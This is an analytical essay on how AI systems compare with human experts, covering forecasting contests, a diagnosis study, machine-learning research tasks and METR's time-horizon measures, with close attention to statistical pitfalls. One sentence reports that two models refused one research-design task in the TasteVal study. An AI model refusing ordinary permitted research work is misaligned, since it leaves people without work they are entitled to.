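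In April, Good Judgment had added in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the forecasters faced a large number of questions under severe time pressure, and that only about eight people answered each one, where the company normally uses 16 or more. Doubling the panel from eight to 16 reduces the variance of the group's error by only 6% if the forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, and by 17% if the correlation is 0.2. Part of the Brier score also comes from chance in the events themselves, which no panel can remove. Time pressure may have done more harm than the small panel, because rushed forecasters may all miss the same news.

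The last complaint about the procedure is that the superforecasters rarely updated their forecasts as news arrived. ForecastBench doesn't score AI systems on revisions within a round either, so this leaves out part of a forecaster's job without clearly favouring one side. Good Judgment thinks people would do better if the test included updating, and cites a Financial Times comparison of superforecasters, markets and an AI system on US interest-rate decisions. Before the September 2025 decision, the superforecasters kept the probability of a cut at 100%. The market's probability was in the low 90s, and the AI's dipped below 90% before it converged.

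The superforecasters were right that the cut would happen, but one correct forecast is weak evidence of skill. Compared with the market's 92%, a forecast of 100% improves the Brier score by 0.0064 when it is right and worsens it by 0.15 when it is wrong. It improves the score on average only if the true probability is above 96%, which a single correct forecast can't establish. The comparison started in November 2024 and the Federal Reserve normally sets rates eight times a year, so there were fewer than twenty decisions. The AI's forecasts also came from a backtest.

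Good Judgment's criticism of the questions is easier to check. It points out that the institute's examples of market questions include whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports statistics and climate records provide much of the information needed to answer both. So the AI's lead on market questions doesn't necessarily show good judgement about new situations. Scoring questions with plenty of past data separately from those with little would show whether it does.

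Before Good Judgment replied, the institute had acknowledged that its human data was old. New superforecasts would fix that part of the problem, but the institute's July announcement of the new round didn't mention teams. Good Judgment expects another round like the last to merely "reset the clock", and has proposed a different contest with continual updating, several kinds of question, and topics that real decision-makers choose.

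### Live contests between teams

Metaculus already runs something close to the contest that Good Judgment wants. Its ten Pros and the bots answer the same new questions at about the same time. The Pros have three days for each question, can see each other's forecasts and can discuss them in comments. The bots can't see any of this. Metaculus compares the two teams' combined forecasts using

100 × ln(b / p)

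where b and p are the probabilities that the bot team and the Pro team gave to what actually happened. A negative score means the Pros did better.

| Contest | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
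| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −6.6 to 6.0 |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives a p-value of 0.935 for the last contest, and the interval in the table is calculated from that figure. If the Pros gave a probability of 60% to the outcome that occurred, a score of −20.03 would correspond to a bot forecast of 49%, −1.25 to 59.3%, and −0.26 to 59.8%.

The Pros' lead was statistically significant in three of the first four contests, and the bots showed no clear improvement until 2026. In July, Good Judgment quoted Metaculus's statement that the Pros had led every quarterly contest "by a large margin". The spring results, which Metaculus published in September, made that statement out of date, because the Pros only tied with the bots. The tie also weakens the argument that teamwork would restore a clear human lead, since these Pros could confer. Larger teams, or teams with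 more practice working together, might do better.

For spring, Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, also reports that the Pro team outscored the bot team on 64% of the 99 questions, a comfortable win if only questions are counted. The average score difference was close to zero because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The average usually matters more to someone who acts on the probabilities, because one badly wrong forecast can do more harm than several that are slightly worse than the other team's.

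Metaculus's contests include more than yes-or-no questions, which Good Judgment says are only a small part of its client work. In spring the bot team scored −2.51 on yes-or-no questions, −5.02 on multiple-choice questions and 3.47 on numeric questions. There were only nine multiple-choice and 27 numeric questions, so these differences could easily be luck. The results don't support the idea that people keep a clear lead when a forecast requires more than a single probability.

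Individual rankings look different from the team results. In spring, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot, even though the two teams were statistically tied. In summer, four of the ten did, and Pros took six of the top ten places.

One reason for the contrast may be that combining forecasts helped the bots more than the Pros. Alone, the best spring bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while groups of two to ten bots scored around −2. The Pros could read each other's forecasts before finalizing theirs, so each may already have had much of the benefit of a group. Their forecasts would then have been closer together, and taking the median would have helped less.

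Metaculus ranks individuals by total points, which also favors forecasters who answer every question. A bot called Preseen-Chestnut answered only 71 of the 99 spring questions and finished below all ten Pros, even though its average score per question was higher than those of six of them. It might not have kept up that average on the other 28.

Crowds of bots do worse than small teams. In summer, all 274 bots combined scored −12.08 against the Pros, compared with −0.26 for the ten best. In spring, adding bots beyond the first ten made the combined forecast worse until it levelled off at around 50. Many of the extra bots were weaker, and over 60 of the 173 in spring were Metaculus's own, most of them running the same instructions with different models. Their errors were probably similar, and taking the median doesn't cancel errors that most of the crowd shares.

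A human crowd on the same site does much better. The Community Prediction, a median of everyone's forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones, has ranked among the site's top ten forecasters in every two-year period since 2016, so it is a stronger baseline than almost any individual user. It includes many people who forecast only occasionally and may mostly answer questions they know something about, whereas a bot normally answers every question.

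### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup gives a different impression of how bots compare with people because it has no selected human team. Bots compete individually against whoever enters. The Cup is open to new and experienced forecasters, with new questions every week and $5,000 in prizes in the autumn 2026 edition.

The three results below are for simple bots that Metaculus itself runs, and *AI forecasting in 2026* ranks each bot in two ways. Frequent forecasters are those who answered more than 75% of the questions.

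| Cup | Rank among all entrants | Rank among frequent forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
| Autumn 2025 | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

In spring 2026 the bot was in the top 3% of all entrants but in the lower half of those who took part regularly. Everyone who beat it was a frequent forecaster, and over a thousand of the people it beat had skipped at least a quarter of the questions. The ranking among regular participants is the better guide to forecasting skill, since someone who answers only three questions can't collect many points, however good the answers are.

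Specialised bots have done better. In the same spring Cup, according to Astral Codex Ten, people took the first two places and a system from the company Preseen came third. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that by 20 August a bot led the interim standings of the summer Cup and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, but compares the results to exhibition matches and says they don't prove that bots are as good as human forecasters.

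Caution about the rankings from a single Cup is sensible, because a Cup has only about fifty questions and luck strongly affects the order. Astral Codex Ten compared the spring top ten with the standings partway through the summer Cup. Two of the people and two of the bots were in the top ten again, while Preseen-Chestnut had dropped to 40th. If a single Cup measured skill precisely, more of the spring top ten would have repeated.

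### How a tie could become evidence of equality

A statistical tie doesn't prove equality, because the contest may have been too small to tell the two sides apart. In the summer 2026 team contest, the score of −0.26 is closer to zero than the −1.25 from spring, but the interval is nearly twice as wide and is compatible with a six-point lead for either the Pros or the bots. The summer result is therefore weaker evidence of equality than the spring result.

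Researchers can test for equality directly if they first agree on a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. If the whole confidence interval for the difference falls inside the margin, they can say that the two sides are equal for practical purposes. Medical researchers use this method to show that a cheaper drug works about as well as an established one.

Suppose the agreed margin were five points in either direction, which would allow the bots to give 57% where the Pros give 60%. The spring interval of −4.87 to 2.37 would just fit, so the result would count as practical equality, but the summer interval would not fit. Neither interval would fit within a margin of three points. Pooling the two contests gives about −1.0, with an interval of −4.1 to 2.1, though the second contest had different bots and newer models. These examples only show how the method works, because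 anyone who chose a margin now could pick one that gives the desired answer.

The right margin depends on the use. An insurer that prices thousands of policies may care about a difference of one point, while a newspaper reader probably wouldn't notice five. A buyer who wants to save money by using bots needs only a lower limit, because bots that did better than the Pros would also be acceptable. With a limit of −5, the spring bots would have passed and the summer bots would have failed.

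A narrow margin requires many questions. If scores vary as much from question to question as they did in spring, an interval of ±2 points requires about 320 questions, and ±1 point requires about 1,300. Ten Pros could not give three days' attention to that many questions in a season. Metaculus could pool several seasons if it kept the same bots throughout, but those bots would be out of date by the end.

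### The best of many entries

Luck probably explains part of the success of both the best of the nine methods for setting interest rates and the winner of a large forecasting contest. Suppose 100 equally skilled forecasters enter a contest, and each one's average score differs from their true level only by chance. The best score will be, on average, about 2.5 standard errors above that level, where the standard error is the typical size of the chance difference.

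| Equally skilled entrants | How far the winner's score exceeds their true level, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 standard errors |
| 100 | 2.5 standard errors |
| 500 | 3.0 standard errors |

In the spring bot tournament, the intervals for the top ten bots were about 8.5 points wide, which implies a standard error of about 2.2 points. With that error, if 100 bots were equally skilled, luck would put the top score about 5.4 points above what their skill would earn on average. The actual top ten had average scores from 13.2 to 18.9, a spread of 5.7 points, so luck alone could explain most of the differences among them. This calculation assumes that each bot's luck is independent, but similar bots get lucky on the same questions, which makes the effect smaller.

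Testing the winners again on new questions removes this luck, as new conversations did for the winners of the persuasion tournament. Metaculus does this for its team contests by picking the ten bots from their results on questions the Pros didn't answer, then scoring them only on questions the Pros did answer. The Pros also qualify through their earlier records.

ForecastBench has no such second stage. By August 2026 its main leaderboard had 273 entries, and the July announcement compared the best of the AI entries with a single superforecaster median. The p-value of 0.41 is not adjusted for selecting the best entry. Some of Cassi's position may be due to luck that would disappear on fresh questions, which is a reason to think the July comparison overstates AI performance.

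Such luck can disappear quickly. On an early version of the leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions, four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecaster median in March 2026. Good Judgment points out that by mid-April three had dropped below it as more questions resolved. Systems now have to wait 50 days before they join the main leaderboard, which reduces the luck in each score but doesn't remove the advantage of having many entries. By July, 17 submissions were above the median on the early leaderboard. Chance is unlikely to explain so many at once, though several came from the same teams and probably shared their errors.

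Dominus tested 527 ForecastBench entries against the market prices for the same questions. Only two entries, Cassi's system and the superforecaster median, did significantly better than the market by the usual standard. Chance alone would produce about two such results among the 90 or so entries that weren't clearly worse than the market, and neither result remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Dominus argues that both still deserve attention because other people had singled them out before the analysis.

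That argument works better for the superforecasters than for Cassi. The superforecasters were the obvious human comparison from the start, whatever their score. The Forecasting Research Institute singled out Cassi's system because it was at the top of this leaderboard, so any good luck that raised its score also helped get it chosen for testing. Its results on questions from after July would be a fairer test.

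A large number of entrants can also make human forecasters look better than they are. In the spring Metaculus Cup, two people finished above the best bot, but they came from a field of more than a thousand. Their result would have been much better evidence that the best human forecasters were still ahead if Metaculus had named them beforehand.

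## Information, tools and time

Two equally skilled forecasters can get different scores if only one has read the morning's news. Comparisons between people and AI have the same problem when the two sides differ in information (what each knows about the task), tools (what each may use) or time (how long each has). The three overlap, since a search engine is a tool that supplies information, but researchers can equalise one and leave the others unequal.

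### Prediction-market prices

In a prediction market, people bet on future events, and the price works as a probability. Every market question on ForecastBench comes with such a price, or a similar figure from a forecasting platform, dated ten days before forecasts are due. A model can score well by repeating that figure. If the price is 95% and such events happen 95% of the time, repeating it gives an average Brier score of 0.0475, where lower is better. Someone who answers 80% without seeing the price averages 0.070, so the model scores much better even if it hasn't analyzed the event.

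GPT-4.5 was the leading AI model on ForecastBench in October 2025, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. A correlation of 1 would mean that the forecasts rose and fell exactly in line with the prices. It would be surprising to reach 0.994 without relying heavily on the prices, although a high correlation doesn't prove copying, since a good independent forecaster would also agree with a good market much of the time.

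Dominus tested 527 entries against the market. After correction for the number of tests, none was significantly more accurate, and 442 were significantly less accurate. Dominus describes this as a test against the price forecasters saw, but the benchmark's scores compare each forecast with the price on the day the forecast was due, which is ten days newer and more accurate. On 3,175 questions with both prices, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843.

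A model that copied the older price would therefore finish about 0.0076 behind the newer one, so some of the 442 may have done no worse than the price they saw. By the same reasoning, the superforecasters and Cassi's system, which came closest to beating the newer price, were probably further ahead of the older one.

In August 2026, repeating the older price would have earned about 70.9 points on the benchmark's 100-point scale, matching or beating 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard.

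The benchmark's team also runs its own standard models twice on the same questions, once with the market price and once without. Seeing the price raised their scores by about 16 points in a typical run. Without it they scored 51.5, barely above the score for answering 50% every time. With it they scored 68.1, which is still less than they would have scored by copying the price unchanged. Cassi led the superforecasters on market questions by only one point. If one side had seen prices and the other hadn't, that could have outweighed any difference in skill.

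### What the superforecasters saw

The superforecasters also had market prices for all 90 of their market questions, and some forecasters used them in their written explanations. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Unequal access to prices therefore does not explain why AI systems drew level with people.

A smaller difference may remain in how recent the prices were. An AI system with web access could look up the latest price just before forecasting. The newer price was better by 0.0076 on average, more than the 0.0047 gap between Cassi's adjusted score and the superforecasters'. A superforecaster with a browser could also have looked up the latest price, but people answering many questions under time pressure may have checked less often than software would. Outside teams don't publish what information their systems receive, and Dominus warns that a forecast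 close to the price doesn't show how the system produced it. A time-stamped log of the pages each side consulted would help settle this.

In Metaculus's team contests, the human Pros had an information advantage because only they could read each other's forecasts and comments. The bots' statistical ties in 2026 may therefore understate how well they would do with the same information.

### How later information gets into a backtest

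A model may have learned a backtest's answers in training, especially if its training data runs later than its developer's stated cut-off date. It may also find them by searching the web. Researchers usually limit the search to pages from before the event, but a page with an old date may contain later edits or links to newer headlines. The order of the results can also hint at the answer. For example, if a little-known politician unexpectedly wins an election, a search engine may then rank old articles about that person more highly. People who recorded their forecasts before the event had none of these advantages.

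Phan, Khoja and colleagues made the best-known early claim of this kind in *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters* (2024). On 177 past questions, their system, built on GPT-4o, had a Brier score of 0.0934 after a statistical correction, better than the human crowd's 0.0952. Before the correction, it scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd.

Corrections like this adjust for habitual over- or underconfidence. For example, if events that a system rates at 80% happen 85% of the time, the correction changes each 80% to 85%. This is a legitimate way to improve forecasts, but the researchers did not apply it to the crowd, whose median can also be too cautious. Correcting both sides or neither would have made the comparison fairer.

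The lead was also so small that a single leaked answer could explain it. Over 177 questions, an average difference of 0.0018 adds up to 0.32. A forecaster who gives 40% to an event that then happens scores 0.36 on that question, while one who already knows the answer scores close to zero.

Danny Halawi, a researcher who had worked on an earlier AI forecasting system, ran the published code on 324 newer questions. The crowd scored 0.141 and the AI 0.195, where lower is better. The crowd's lead was 30 times the size of the AI's lead in the first test. The newer questions were harder, since the crowd's score was worse too, but difficulty alone doesn't explain why the order reversed. Halawi also pointed out that GPT-4o could name the person who became Speaker of the US House of Representatives in late October 2023, although the researchers had assumed that its training data ended earlier that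 month. Phan defended the system in a reply.

The AIA Forecaster, from the investment firm Bridgewater, was a stronger system. In a 2025 technical report, Alur, Stadie and colleagues tested it on questions from ForecastBench's July 2024 round. It scored 0.108, against 0.111 for the superforecasters (lower is better), who had answered before anyone knew the outcomes. If each leaked answer cut the system's error on that question from the average to zero, leaks on about 3% of questions would produce that lead.

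The researchers also ran a live test, which removes the risk of leakage but was too small to measure such a slight difference. If the gap between the two sides' scores has a standard deviation of 0.1 across questions, measuring the average gap to within 0.003 would take about 4,300 questions. On questions from heavily traded prediction markets, the system's forecasts did worse than the market price, but combining the two beat the price alone.

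Live contests have since provided better evidence about current systems than either backtest. The two claims are still useful as a warning against trusting very small leads on old questions.

### Physicians without reference books

A ban on outside help can disadvantage one side much more than the other, even when it applies to both. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a step-by-step exercise. The physician or AI system starts with a short description of the patient, asks questions, orders tests and then gives a diagnosis. The AI system's best result was 85.5% of cases diagnosed correctly, while the 21 physicians averaged 20%. A cheaper version of the system reached 80% while ordering tests worth about $2,400 per case, compared with almost $3,000 for the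 physicians.

The physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks, search engines or AI. This restriction was reasonable because the cases and their solutions are online, and a search could have turned up the answer. But a doctor who suspects a rare disease normally looks it up or asks a specialist. The AI system had learned much of the medical literature in training, so a ban on looking things up hindered it far less.

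The physicians were also generalists, and the journal picks cases that challenge specialists. The study supports the claim that the AI system diagnoses unusual cases better than generalists working from memory. Reference books might well have narrowed the gap without closing it, because closing it would have required more than quadrupling the physicians' accuracy. A new test could use unpublished cases, so that physicians could consult their usual sources without finding the answer in them.

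On ForecastBench, a difference in tools has put AI at a disadvantage. The benchmark's standard runs give models no web search or other tools, though outside teams may use any they like. The superforecasters could read the news, so comparing them with a model in a standard run provides little evidence of how well that model could forecast with a search engine.

### Experts with the same AI coder

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) compared people and AI models at designing machine-learning experiments, and gave them much more equal tools and time. Its eight tasks covered problems such as choosing training data, adapting existing models and predicting human preferences.

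The person or model described each experiment in words, and an AI coder, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote all the code, ran it on a single high-end chip and reported the results. The person or model then decided what to try next. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time within 120 hours overall. The coder was not told whether its instructions came from a person or a model.

The 24 experts had research experience related to their tasks and had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Before starting, each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field and writing a short review. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

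The main measure is how much chip time each side needs to reach the same score. If the best expert needs 20 hours of chip time and a model needs 10, the model's efficiency is 2. The final score is measured separately, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1.

| | Efficiency | 95% interval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 |
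| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 | 1.13 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69 to 2.33 | 1.11 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | | 1.00 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 | 1.01 |

Of these models, only Opus 5.5 was clearly more efficient than the best experts. The intervals are wide because there were only eight tasks and results differed greatly between them. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused to do one task, but leaving it out for everyone barely changed their results.

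### The best of three experts

This study compares the models' average result over six runs of each task with a human baseline, which is the best human attempt at that task. People made 24 attempts at the eight tasks, or three per task on average.

This choice can matter a great deal. Suppose three experts would need 10, 20 and 40 hours to reach a certain score, and an AI model needs 10. The model is as fast as the fastest expert and twice as fast as the middle one. If experts' scores follow a bell curve, the best of three will on average be about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Jaffe and Sherburn give no figure for the average expert attempt, but they report large differences between experts, so 2.3 would understate Opus 5.5's advantage over a typical expert.

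The best of three recruited experts may still fall well short of the best people in the field. The experts were also learning an unfamiliar way of working. Monitoring software rejected an average of 5.6 of their proposals per attempt, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. Most of the experts' rejected proposals contained too little detail. Their rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten hours of chip time than in the first ten. Rejected proposals used no chip time and nobody ran out of overall time, so the rejections probably had a limited effect on the experts' scores.

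The ban on AI advice may matter more. It makes the experts a good baseline for unaided human judgement, but many researchers in 2026 would discuss their experiments with an AI model. An employer deciding whether to replace a researcher would want to know how well the researcher does with that help.

In one extra experiment, people had more information than the models. Normally both sides saw a score for each solution they submitted. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores and the scoring method from two models, because real research rarely has such a clear measure of progress. The efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The experts never did the tasks without scores, so 0.54 is a minimum for how the model would compare with experts working under the same restriction.

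The experts might lose less than the models in such a test. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any smaller improvement. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. This caution should help more when there is no reliable score to follow.

### When more time changed the leader

*RE-Bench* (2024), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is the classic example of a result that depends on the time limit. Wijk, Lin and colleagues gave AI agents and 61 human experts the same seven machine-learning research tasks.

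| Total time per task | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were slightly ahead |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the best AI agent |

All three rows come from the same study, so a headline saying that AI beats experts at research would have been defensible, and so would the opposite. People need time to understand a problem before they can improve on the starting point, while the AI agents made progress quickly but gained less from extra hours.

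The total time could also be split between several attempts, with only the best one counting. The 32-hour human result comes from eight-hour attempts, so it doesn't show what one person could do in 32 hours. The AI agents often did better with many short attempts than with one long one. Letting each side divide its time in the most useful way is a good way to compare them at their best, but it may not match how either would work on a real project.

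The RE-Bench result is now two years old, and newer models make better use of long periods. In TasteVal, 43% of Fable 5.1's attempts improved after the thirtieth hour of chip time, compared with 21% for the older GPT-5. Opus 5.5's efficiency stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 whether Jaffe and Sherburn set the time limit at 10 hours or 40, and they found no clear sign that a longer limit would put the experts ahead again. The tasks differ from those in RE-Bench, but it is no longer safe to assume that people will overtake AI after eight hours.

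Time matters in persuasion too, where the AI's lead over coached debaters vanished when researchers held it to human writing speed and length.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR's later work uses human time mainly to measure how hard a task is. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Researchers estimate how long a human expert takes over each task, and then fit a curve for how an AI model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The curve can be written as

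chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the human time, b controls how steeply success falls, and h is the model's time horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. If h is 8 hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

The best current models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour for the best model in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons have recently doubled about every 3.6 months. They also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

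Models have done less well on tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on hard-to-score work too. Still, a lead on tasks with a clear right answer is weak evidence of a lead at designing policies or choosing research questions.

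A horizon of 27 hours refers to how long tasks take people. It doesn't mean that the model works for 27 hours, or that it equals a person who has 27 hours to spend. The accuracy of the human times depends on whom METR timed and which attempts it counted.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, points out that the human time for a task is the average over successful attempts only. Leaving out failures makes people look more capable than they were and hard tasks look shorter. Accounting for failed attempts raised AI time horizons by 28% to 47%. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between individuals would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, so a ten-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

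These corrections changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because they moved old and new models' horizons by similar proportions. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks. If it did, those tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, and the doubling time could be wrong as well.

Long tasks are the hardest to time because few people can spend several days on a test. METR (2026) estimated that 31 of the 228 tasks in its expanded January 2026 collection would take people eight hours or more. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that researchers more often guess human times for long tasks than measure them. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. As AI models improve, their ratings depend increasingly on tasks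 whose human baselines are informed guesses.

Equal ratios of human time don't correspond to equal increases in difficulty for AI either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) compared how long 228 tasks took people with how difficult they were for 26 AI systems. Among tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

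### Matching by hours, cost or result

Researchers can give people and AI the same time, give them the same budget, or measure what each needs to reach the same result. TasteVal has enough data to compare these approaches.

| What is equal | Opus 5.5 against the best expert |
|---|---|
| Chip time | After 40 hours, its final score is 14% higher |
| Result | It needs about 17 hours of chip time where the expert needs 40 |
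| Cost | One expert attempt costs as much as about 32 AI attempts |

The first two rows describe the same contest, but "14% better" sounds modest and "less than half the time" sounds dramatic. Progress on these tasks slows as solutions improve, so a large saving in time can correspond to a small gain in score. The second row would matter more to a laboratory short of chips, and the first to one that needs the best possible solution.

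"The same time" can also mean several things. In TasteVal, it means time spent on the chip. The median AI attempt took 48 hours from start to finish, while the median expert worked for 67 hours, not counting sleep and weekends. A limit of 48 hours from start to finish would have given most experts far less time to think. An AI developer can also run many copies of a model at once, so giving both sides the same elapsed time does not limit how much work the AI side does.

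Matching by cost deals with this, because every extra copy costs money. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, including pay at $119 an hour. The study's baseline is the best of three experts, and paying all three costs about $27,000 per task, the price of 97 AI attempts. Nobody has tested how well Opus 5.5 would do with that budget. Repeating the same approach 97 times would probably bring diminishing returns, though spending more on each attempt might help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think more between experiments, its cost rose by 53% and its efficiency by an estimated 38%, although the interval for that gain includes zero.

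Costs also change quickly. In early tests, a minor software change cut the cost of the model that designed the experiments by about 80% without affecting its results. A comparison matched by cost could therefore be out of date within months, even if neither side had become better at research.

Matching by result gives an answer in familiar units such as hours saved. For example, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Adding a group with no AI to this design would show how much of the result people could achieve alone.

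Researchers still have to choose the target with care, because the choice can determine which side looks better. In RE-Bench, the AI agents would have looked much faster than people if the target had been a modest score that they reached within two hours, but incapable if it had been a score that only people reached, after many more hours. Researchers can avoid this problem by publishing each side's score at every hour and every level of spending, so that readers can look up the time, budget or result that matters to them.
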